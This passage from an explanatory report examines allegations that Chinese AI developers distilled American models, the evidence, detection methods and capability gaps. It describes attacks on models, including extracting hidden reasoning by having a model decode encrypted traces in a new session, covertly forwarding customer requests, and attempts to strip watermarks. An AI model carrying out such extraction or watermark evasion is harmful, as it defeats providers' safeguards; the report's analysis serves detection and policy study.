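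Anthropic says the exchanges helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 in February, before the period in which Anthropic counted the exchanges. For the claim about Qwen 3.5 to be true, Alibaba must also have collected responses earlier, or kept revising the model after its release.

In two weeks of July, DeepSeek allegedly made about 80 times as many exchanges with Claude as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. But the July figure allegedly also includes requests from DeepSeek's own customers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. In one such case, an IT operator working with data from a Russian government agency unknowingly exposed live database credentials to Anthropic.

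A developer that forwards a customer's request can return the answer to the customer and also save it for training. Anthropic says that Moonshot kept at least some of the answers. The counts are therefore an upper limit on how many of the observed exchanges went into training, and the true number could be much lower. Anthropic also describes other uses, saying that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its internal infrastructure and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up reasoning traces it already had.

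In China, Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) led with the claim that Chinese models had leaked Chinese users' data to Anthropic. Chinese companies that logged their sessions with Kimi or DeepSeek could in principle help test the allegation by looking for answers that read like Claude's.

So far, all of these counts come from the accuser's own records. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank that takes the threat seriously, labels the February and June figures as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. It combines them into a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges, although the counts for the four companies add up to 45.35 million, because Anthropic had rounded February's total to "over 16 million". A larger problem is that any such total combines different periods and different uses.

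### Kimi K3 and five weeks of Fable

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. Moonshot said K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

Six days later, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and two other senior officials made similar claims of intellectual property theft (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

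Kratsios did not explain the basis for the government's claim, and Moonshot did not answer questions from CyberScoop. The Chinese embassy called the claim "entirely unfounded", SiliconANGLE reported. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called K3 "pretty good" and said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled it from OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to technical innovations in K3. Outsiders could compare K3's writing with Claude's, but the government gave them no evidence to examine.

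Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, so Moonshot had at most 37 days to use it before releasing K3. DeepSeek needed nearly two months to pre-train V3, which is about a quarter of K3's size. Moonshot may have more or better chips, but it must have done most of K3's pre-training before Fable was available, so Fable can't have contributed much to that stage.

Fine-tuning needs far less text. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period. At that pace, Moonshot would have collected 800,000 responses, the size of R1's fine-tuning set, in under four weeks. Alibaba allegedly reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, and at that rate it would have collected as many in under seven hours.

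Training on the responses is quick too. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, at about 250 billion a day, so the same machines could have trained on 5 billion tokens of responses in half an hour. K3 is bigger and real fine-tuning is less efficient, but even a hundred times as long would be about two days.

The steps after that are slower, because reinforcement learning can take weeks and Moonshot also had to test the model and prepare the release. To use Fable's answers as a starting point for reinforcement learning, Moonshot would have had to collect most of them in June. It could also have used Fable later, to grade attempts or fill particular gaps in K3's programming ability. Five weeks is enough time for Fable to have made K3 noticeably better at some things, but not to account for most of what K3 can do.

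Older Claude models are a better candidate. Moonshot had months to collect their answers, and Anthropic alleges that it did so on a large scale. In the ten days of forwarded requests, the vast majority went to Opus, the tier below Fable. Anthropic says that the campaigns it attributed to particular Chinese developers since February targeted Opus-class models, and that only one of the distillation cases in its report involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which wanted the model's hacking skills and gave up when Anthropic's safeguards hindered it.

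Anthropic, whose model Moonshot supposedly copied, has published a detailed account of Moonshot's behavior during the relevant months, but the account doesn't back the White House's central claim. Anthropic may have left evidence out, and "the vast majority" allows for some requests to Fable. Still, the public case that K3 learned from Claude in general is now much stronger than the case that it learned from Fable.

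### The joint advisory and its dates

In early September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI repeated the Fable claim as part of the broadest accusation so far. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development.

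The agencies make an unusually specific claim about DeepSeek. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company distilled data from 12 American models "to train their R1 and V3 models". But most of those models came out after R1. The table lists the alleged teacher models alongside DeepSeek's own releases, leaving out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" because OpenAI never released models with exactly those names.

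| Date | DeepSeek's releases | Alleged teachers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | | GPT-4 |
| May 2024 | | GPT-4o |
| December 2024 | V3 | |
| January 2025 | R1 | |
| February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 |
| March 2025 | V3-0324 | |
| Spring 2025 | | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews |
| May 2025 | R1-0528 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July 2025 | | Grok 4 |
| August 2025 | V3.1 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
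| December 2025 | V3.2 | |

Of the models on the agencies' list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and, if that is what the agencies meant by "GPT-4 Mini", GPT-4o mini could have helped to train the original V3 and R1. None of these is a reasoning model. The list omits o1, which would matter most for R1 and whose traces OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of taking.

Later versions explain part of the mismatch. DeepSeek kept using the names V3 and R1 for updated models, and an update from May 2025 could have been trained on Claude 3.7's outputs. If "V3" covers everything up to V3.2, the release dates of all the teacher models fit. But the agencies describe R1 as "released in early 2025" and say the distillation for these models happened by mid-2025, before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September. Most likely, someone listed every American model that DeepSeek had used by late 2025 and attached the list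 to its two best-known products.

The entries for other companies have similar problems. The agencies say MiniMax improved its M2 model with outputs from Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, about three weeks after M2. MiniMax released an updated M2 in December, which might again explain the discrepancy. The list of teacher models for Moonshot includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI offers for free under a license that lets anyone build on them.

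The campaigns may still have been real despite these errors. Intelligence agencies may have good evidence that they can't publish, and a badly edited list can still come from real intercepts or company logs. But the sections on DeepSeek and Moonshot contain no prompts, account records or counts of exchanges. Outsiders can mainly check the lists, and the one for R1 fails that check. For the original R1, the advisory adds the agencies' authority to OpenAI's earlier claim but no testable evidence.

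The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the real cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek said in its V3 report that the figure covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. At the prices in the previous section, buying enough responses for a large fine-tuning set would have added well under a million dollars. If DeepSeek did distil, the main omission from the $5.6 million is the far larger sum that American developers had spent on training the teacher models.

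China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The spokesperson also said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the US acted against Chinese AI companies on this pretext. The spokesperson's reply did not cover the false accounts and forwarded requests, which are the American companies' main complaint.

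### OpenAI's report of 30 September

The next accusation, from OpenAI, was much smaller and more precise. OpenAI said that on 1 July it noticed low-level attempts to extract its models' reasoning. It saw 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when it shut the operation down. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), the users copied encrypted reasoning out of one conversation and asked the model in another to turn it back into plain text.

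OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. It said it didn't know whether all of the activity was connected, and it published no evidence for the attribution.

However, an accusation Anthropic made three weeks earlier offers some corroboration. It accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of using almost the same trick on Claude. They allegedly saved the encoded reference to Claude's hidden reasoning, opened a new session, and had Claude convert it back into the full trace. Outside researchers also reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, so the method does work. Two competitors described the same unusual technique in the same summer and named the same company. They may not have reached that conclusion separately, since both share information about such campaigns with other developers, but this is still the closest thing to a second source in any of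 the cases against Moonshot.

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the surge that OpenAI measured. Any reasoning that Moonshot collected in that surge came too late for K3 as first released, though it could have gone into a later model. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it would not share more "for security reasons", and Moonshot had not answered CyberScoop's request for comment by the time of publication.

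## Can it be shown from a model itself that it was trained on another's outputs?

The strongest evidence in these disputes, such as the account records behind Anthropic's accusations, is in logs that only the provider can read. But anyone can query a finished model, and if the developer has published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can also calculate the probability it assigns to any text.

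A resemblance between two models is easier to find than to explain, because a model can pick up another's habits without its developer ever querying that other model. The public web contains many chatbot answers, and developers train on the web. DeepSeek gave this explanation for any trace of OpenAI's models in V3. Habits can also pass through an intermediary. If one developer trains on Claude's answers and publishes the resulting model, a second developer may legally train on that model's answers and end up with a model that sounds like Claude.

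### What a model calls itself

The easiest test is to ask the model what it is. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, tried 32 prompts on each of 102 models, in English and Chinese. Thirty-eight models identified themselves as a different model at least once. Kimi K2.5 did so 39% of the time, and answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude.

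That is weaker evidence for what Anthropic alleges about Moonshot than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another, and hardly anyone thinks Anthropic distilled DeepSeek. Claude probably picked up the names from Chinese text online, where many assistants introduce themselves that way.

Hidden instructions can also change the answer, so the survey left out 25 models for which every available host added them. Another innocent explanation is that the model is built on the one it names. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. One that named DeepSeek came from TNG, a German company that makes models by merging DeepSeek's open weights, so its answer was nearly right. Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI", which looks like an invention. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) points out that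 outsiders usually know too little about a model's design and data to tell invention from copying.

A model that gives its correct name may still have been trained on another model's outputs. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used an automated jailbreaking tool to get models to misidentify themselves. The base version of Qwen 2.5 72B claimed a false identity in 21% of attempts, while the version trained to follow instructions never did. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate was 29% for the base version and 8% for the instruction-trained version. Lee and colleagues interpret the higher rates as a sign of more distillation, but a simpler explanation is that base models haven't yet been taught their names. Either way, ordinary fine-tuning removes most of the false claims, so a developer who wants to hide distillation can easily get rid of them.

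### Shared style

Lee and colleagues also had a language model grade how closely various models' answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 got 4.10, slightly more than Microsoft's Phi-4, whose makers openly used text generated by OpenAI's models. Llama 3.1 got 3.63, and an earlier version of GPT-4o itself got 4.24. On a cruder measure based on shared word pairs, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.220, close to Llama's 0.213, while Phi-4 scored 0.277, the highest apart from GPT-4o's own score.

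A style test needs models known to have been trained on another's outputs, like Phi-4, and models that certainly learned nothing from the suspected teacher, which are now hard to find. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) got around this by distilling small students themselves, so they knew each student's teacher. They tested one standard measure of similarity in meaning with four candidate teachers, where guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. It identified the true teacher every time when that was Llama 3.3, and never when it was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

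### Kimi K3 and Claude Opus

The most interesting style comparison so far concerns Kimi K3 and appears in an appendix to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning from closed models through a flaw that the providers have since patched, then used some of it to look for signs that recent open-weight models had trained on such reasoning.

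They took 30 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Half were in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). For each problem, they put the first 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning at the start of K3's own reasoning, then let K3 write the rest and the whole visible answer. For one geometry problem, the opening was only four tokens long, "This is a known".

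They then measured how many single words, word pairs and word triples K3's answer shared with the first 100 tokens of Opus's answer, and did the same for answers K3 wrote without the borrowed opening. Because answers vary from one attempt to the next, they drew batches of 1, 10, 50 and 100 answers, kept the closest match in each batch, and averaged the four results.

A control model, Inkling, went through the same procedure. K3 and Inkling then got openings from each other, so neither saw text from a closed model. The table shows each model's overlap with the answer of the model that supplied the opening.

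| Answering model | Source of opening | Problems | Overlap with opening | Overlap without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | STEM | 0.305 | 0.160 | 0.000017 |
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.289 | 0.203 | 0.0000063 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | STEM | 0.217 | 0.205 | 0.074 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | Other | 0.241 | 0.239 | 0.55 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | STEM | 0.359 | 0.337 | 0.12 |
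| Kimi K3 | Inkling | Other | 0.272 | 0.263 | 0.55 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | STEM | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.72 |
| Inkling | Kimi K3 | Other | 0.320 | 0.306 | 0.033 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the opening had no effect. With eight comparisons, one p-value may well fall below the usual 0.05 by luck, so the researchers used a stricter threshold of about 0.006. Only the comparison for K3 with an opening from Opus met it. K3's overlap with Opus rose on 29 of the 30 problems.

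Without the opening words of Opus's reasoning, K3 resembled Opus less than Inkling did, so an ordinary style comparison would have given no reason to suspect that K3 was trained on Opus's outputs. Adding those few words moved K3 strikingly far towards Opus's way of writing answers, as if K3 had learned to associate Opus's reasoning with that style.

The controls make two other explanations unlikely: that Opus's openings make any model write like Opus, and that K3 imitates whichever model wrote its opening. But they leave a third possible, because the researchers scored K3's answers after Inkling's openings only against Inkling's answers. K3 might have both a terse style and a chattier one that happens to be more like Opus, and any plainly written opening might bring out the chattier one. Scoring the answers K3 gave after Inkling's openings against Opus's answers would test this.

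Panfilov and colleagues found a similar shift in reasoning style. Openings from Opus moved the style of both K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 towards that of Opus, and openings from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol moved K3's style towards Sol's. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Inkling showed no comparable change.

They state that the analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". They tested few problems, mostly of the kind found in benchmarks, and the recovered reasoning may differ from the original. They also couldn't control how the hosting companies had configured the models. Even if K3 did learn from Opus's text, the experiment can't show who collected it. The result fits Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot mostly queried Opus, but it isn't evidence for or against the White House's claim about Fable.

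### How probable the teacher's text is

Training a model on a text raises the probability it assigns to that text and to similar text. Researchers often express this as perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. The obvious test is whether the alleged teacher's outputs have unusually low perplexity under the suspect model.

Unfortunately, some text is easy for every model to predict. When Rawat and colleagues tried the obvious test on their own students, it identified the teacher in 29% of cases when that was Llama and in none when it was Qwen or GPT-OSS. They fixed this by comparing the suspect with an earlier version of itself. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's output $y$, the score is:

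$$f = \ell_R(x,y) - \ell_S(x,y)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average loss per token, which is higher for less predictable text, $S$ is the suspect and $R$ is the earlier version. Suppose the suspect's loss is 0.5 on teacher A's text and 0.9 on teacher B's, while the earlier version's losses were 0.5 and 1.2. B is the better candidate because only its text has become easier to predict, even though the suspect's loss is lower on A's text.

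With this correction, the test identified the right teacher for all 19 students, and in one experiment 32 training examples were enough. It also picked DeepSeek R1 out of ten candidates for all seven publicly released models known to have been trained on R1's outputs. When it used only R1's final answers, without the reasoning, it got none of the seven right. Closed providers hide their models' reasoning, so the test works worst on models distilled from their APIs.

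Establishing that any of the candidates was a model's teacher is also harder than picking the likeliest one. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list and set the threshold for naming a teacher without using any of its students, the test named a wrong teacher in 5 of 19 cases. It named no wrong teachers for the seven R1 students when the threshold for each was set using the other six. Someone would therefore need several known students of Claude before they could fairly use the test on an alleged one.

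Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, also tried the method on disputed cases. They found signs that Alibaba's QwQ-32B had learned from R1, which came out between QwQ's preview and its final release. For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. This is weak evidence for OpenAI's accusation, because the researchers compared R1 with an earlier model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, that is much smaller and weaker. In a second test, they looked for o1's tendency to use unusual characters. R1 scored about 13 times as high as the highest of four student models that they had deliberately trained on o1's outputs. R1 is very unlikely to have been trained on 13 times as much o1 output, so the poor choice of comparison model probably explains much of the score.

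When the researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the closest matches were R1 and the QwQ preview. The reference model for that test was even worse, the old OpenAI model GPT-2 XL. The researchers suggest that o1 may have influenced GPT-OSS, R1 and the QwQ preview. If so, the test wrongly identified R1 and the QwQ preview as sources for GPT-OSS when they only shared an influence with it. The researchers call these results preliminary.

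A related approach is to train models for comparison. In *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) trained 50 small models on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same questions, then checked which group each suspect model resembled. Answers to a single question gave little evidence, but combining 500 questions separated the groups perfectly. With 50 innocent models to compare against, the p-value can't go below 1/51, or about 0.02, which isn't very strong evidence if investigators test many models. If they tested 100 models at that threshold, 10 of them distilled, they would catch all 10 but also accuse about two of the 90 innocent ones.

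The test assumes that the questions come from the suspect's training data, so the investigator again needs the provider's logs. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a distilled model tends to produce more near-certain tokens when answering questions it trained on, which might help to check a list of suspected questions. More seriously, none of Chen and Du's innocent models had trained on anyone's reasoning, so the test might wrongly flag a developer that had lawfully used reasoning traces from an open-weight model, simply because the developer's model writes out its reasoning.

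Panfilov and colleagues also report that K3 and GLM-5.2 assigned much higher probability to passages from Opus and Sol than Inkling or DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. This compares different models with each other, not a suspect model with its own earlier version. K3 is also very large, and larger models tend to predict most text better.

### Marks planted in advance

The tests so far look for traces that a teacher leaves by accident, but a provider can also plant one deliberately, as a watermark. The best-known kind uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the model favour the green ones. A student trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference, which *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls radioactivity. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports detecting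 it with a p-value of 0.00001 when no more than 5% of the student's fine-tuning data carried the watermark.

If half the tokens are green, a model that has never seen the marked text should choose green about half the time. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a cautious p-value for a student that chooses green tokens with frequency $g$ over $n$ different contexts:

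$$p = \exp\left(-2n(g - 0.5)^2\right)$$

If the student chooses green tokens 51% of the time, $p$ is about 0.14 over 10,000 contexts, which is weak evidence, but about two in a billion over 100,000. This test is much better than comparing a suspect with a handful of other models, because a random secret key determines which tokens are green, and a model that happened to write like Claude would not be expected to favor them.

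Favouring green tokens makes the teacher's answers worse. Xu and colleagues reduce the damage by favouring the green tokens that a stand-in student already finds likely. On school mathematics problems, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy. But at the strength used in one experiment, the teacher solved only 52% of the problems, whereas the same teacher scored 89% without a watermark in a separate study on similar problems. No provider would give its ordinary customers answers that much worse. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the responses sent to suspicious users, but the student may then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked responses, and the signal weakens as the marked share falls.

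That separate study, by Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, plants a phrase instead. A second language model rewrites 10% of the reasoning traces to include an arbitrary association between a trigger and a target. A tester later gives the suspect the trigger and looks for the target. (The same paper also rewrites traces to spoil them for training.)

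With 20 queries, this test detected the mark in at least 99% of trials for each of three students, and gave false alarms in at most 2%. With five queries, it detected the mark almost every time in two of the students, but in only 55% of trials for the third. The teacher's accuracy rose slightly, to 91%, perhaps because the rewriting model corrected some mistakes. A red-and-green watermark went undetected in both Llama students with so few queries.

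Ma and colleagues tried to remove the phrase by deleting the three tokens on either side of every equals sign, by paraphrasing the traces, and by using a distillation method designed to remove watermarks. The phrase was still detectable after all three, and the student models got worse at mathematics. Paraphrasing even made the phrase easier to detect.

These are good results, but the largest student had 8 billion parameters and the experiments stopped at supervised fine-tuning. A developer like Moonshot would follow that with a lot of reinforcement learning, which might weaken the mark. The distiller also didn't know what mark to look for. The false-alarm rates come from repeated trials with different prompts on the same three student models, so they don't show how often the test would flag an unrelated model.

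### Standards of proof

If a model gives another model's name as its own or writes in a similar style, that could justify asking its developer for training records. Neither should be enough for a penalty. The K3 result is better evidence than either and a good reason to repeat the experiment with more problems and more control models, but it doesn't show that distillation is more likely than not.

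A probability test could show that a model was more likely than not trained on another's outputs, which is the standard civil courts commonly use, if the investigator had the teacher's reasoning, a recent earlier version of the suspect model and some known students for calibration. If the teacher is closed, its provider would have to supply most of this. It would still be hard to tell whether the suspect was trained on the teacher's outputs or on those of one of its students.

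Only a watermark planted in the teacher model's outputs could plausibly prove beyond reasonable doubt that another model was trained on them. The provider would need to deposit the watermark's key with a third party before the suspect model was released. Otherwise, the provider could test a thousand keys afterwards, and one of them would probably give a p-value near 0.001 by chance.

Marked text can reach the web, so a mark that every customer receives shows that a student learned from the teacher's outputs, but not how its developer got them. If the provider used a separate key for each group of suspicious accounts, a match would link the student to text that one group had bought. The account holders could still have published or resold that text, so the provider would also need evidence of who the account holders were. So far, no public accusation against a Chinese developer has relied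 on this kind of mark.

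## How close does the copy come to the original, and do its safeguards survive?

### The imitation models of 2023

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University bought 52,000 responses from one of OpenAI's models for less than $500. They spent under $100 more on computing to fine-tune Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on those responses, and named the result Alpaca. Later that month, another academic team released Vicuna, a larger LLaMA fine-tuned on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. When the team used GPT-4 to grade both models' answers, Vicuna's total score was about 90% of ChatGPT's.

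*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) tested whether ChatGPT could be copied for a few hundred dollars, as then seemed possible. The study fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge and programming, the copies did little better than the models they started from. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers barely helped, and starting from a better base model helped far more. The copies had learned ChatGPT's confident, tidy style, which raters who didn't check the facts mistook for ability.

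The student did get much better at answering factual questions when the researchers trained it on ChatGPT's output for that task alone. The campaigns that Anthropic alleges were closer to this narrow imitation, because the distillers mostly wanted specific skills such as programming and tool use.

### What reasoning traces changed

The imitation data of 2023 mostly contained finished answers. Reasoning traces also contain the steps that lead to them, and DeepSeek's release of R1 provided a good measure of how much those steps help a student model. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on the 800,000 examples from R1's own training, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Epoch AI lists the percentage scores of four students that started as Qwen 2.5 models.

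| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters in total. The largest student is about a twentieth of that size but reaches around 90% of R1's score on AIME and GPQA, and a higher percentage on MATH.

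Smaller students fall further behind R1 on some benchmarks than on others. The 7B student is within 5 points of R1 on MATH but 22 points behind on GPQA, where the smallest student isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPQA depends more on factual knowledge, and a small model can store fewer facts, however well it has learned to reason.

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, and it scored 47% on AIME, far below the distilled student's 72.6%. In the Oxford team's experiments, reinforcement learning usually beat distillation, but their main teacher had only 14 billion parameters. A teacher as strong as R1 can evidently help a student more than a moderate amount of reinforcement learning does. DeepSeek's students also had R1's full reasoning traces, which a customer of a closed model has to extract with deceptive prompts or reconstruct.

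### How much computing distillation saves

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether distillation could make up for this gap, and guessed that it probably reduces the computing needed several-fold, but not ten-fold.

The evidence is patchy. One way to measure how much pre-training distillation saves is to estimate how much more an ordinary Qwen model would need to match a model distilled from R1. It would need several times as much to match it on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. Epoch AI finds such a large difference between two tests suspicious, and prefers evidence from models that do well on many tests.

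The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in training tokens. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, but human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on some other tests, especially those that need a lot of factual recall.

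The Olmo 3 figures measure savings in data and the mini model figures measure savings in parameters, so they aren't directly comparable. OpenAI also has complete access to its teacher models, including their probabilities and hidden reasoning, so its mini models show what distillation can do under the best conditions.

Epoch AI expects much larger savings for a developer that only wants a narrow skill, and smaller savings when the student model is tiny. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. It also warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, which would make the savings look larger than they are.

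### The lag behind closed models

Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding when a closed model first reached the same level. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 finding that the average lag was about three months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. That calculation runs only to about the end of 2025 and includes the early period when Chinese developers were far behind.

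Kimi K3 came closer. SCSP reports a score of 158 for K3 and 163 for Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 had scored about 158 in April, twelve weeks before K3's release, which suggests a lag of around three months. But the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 is 155 to 166, so a lag estimated from one pair of models could easily be wrong by a few months. A separate index from the testing company Artificial Analysis also put K3 close behind, with 57 points to Fable's 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 59, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

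The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models. The gap was about two months on the tests DeepSeek chose.

CAISI estimates a single ability $\theta_i$ for each model and a difficulty $\delta_j$ for each task. The probability that the model solves the task is then:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

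CAISI scores ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success on any task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time, the formula predicts that DeepSeek's model would succeed about 22% of the time.

The real results are less even than the formula implies. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on six of CAISI's nine benchmarks.

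| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 46 | 71 |

DeepSeek's model nearly matches the others on public science and mathematics tests. It is far behind on PortBench, which CAISI has never published, and on a version of ARC-AGI-2 that few outsiders have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern: open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not, and the test's questions may also end up in the training data.

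CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, whose secretary responded to an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek by saying that American AI "dominates". But CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. It also doesn't always find an eight-month lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, released in June, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

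### Why a small lag doesn't show copying

A developer can follow a competitor closely without training on any model's answers. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies had their own reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI cites both cases and notes that knowing something is possible may persuade competitors to put more effort into it.

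Some of K3's performance does not come from a teacher model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that K3 is nearly twice the size of DeepSeek V4. Moonshot also changed how the model's layers draw on earlier ones. In its experiments, models with this change performed as well as a standard design while using 20% less training computation.

The history of the lag doesn't show its cause either. Using approximate values read off Epoch AI's chart, SCSP puts the gap between American and Chinese models at 26 points in September 2023, 3 points when R1 came out in January 2025, and 9 points that November. So the gap grew during a year when, according to American agencies, Chinese companies were distilling on an industrial scale. It might have grown faster without distillation, but the index can't show whether it would have. SCSP considers distillation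 a serious threat, but says that "convergence does not establish causation".

Chinese models come closer to the frontier on science and programming than on abstract puzzles. CNAS suggests that science and programming skills may be easier to extract through distillation, but concedes that the pattern fits equally well with Chinese developers focusing their limited computing power on skills that customers pay for.

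### How much do Chinese developers depend on it?

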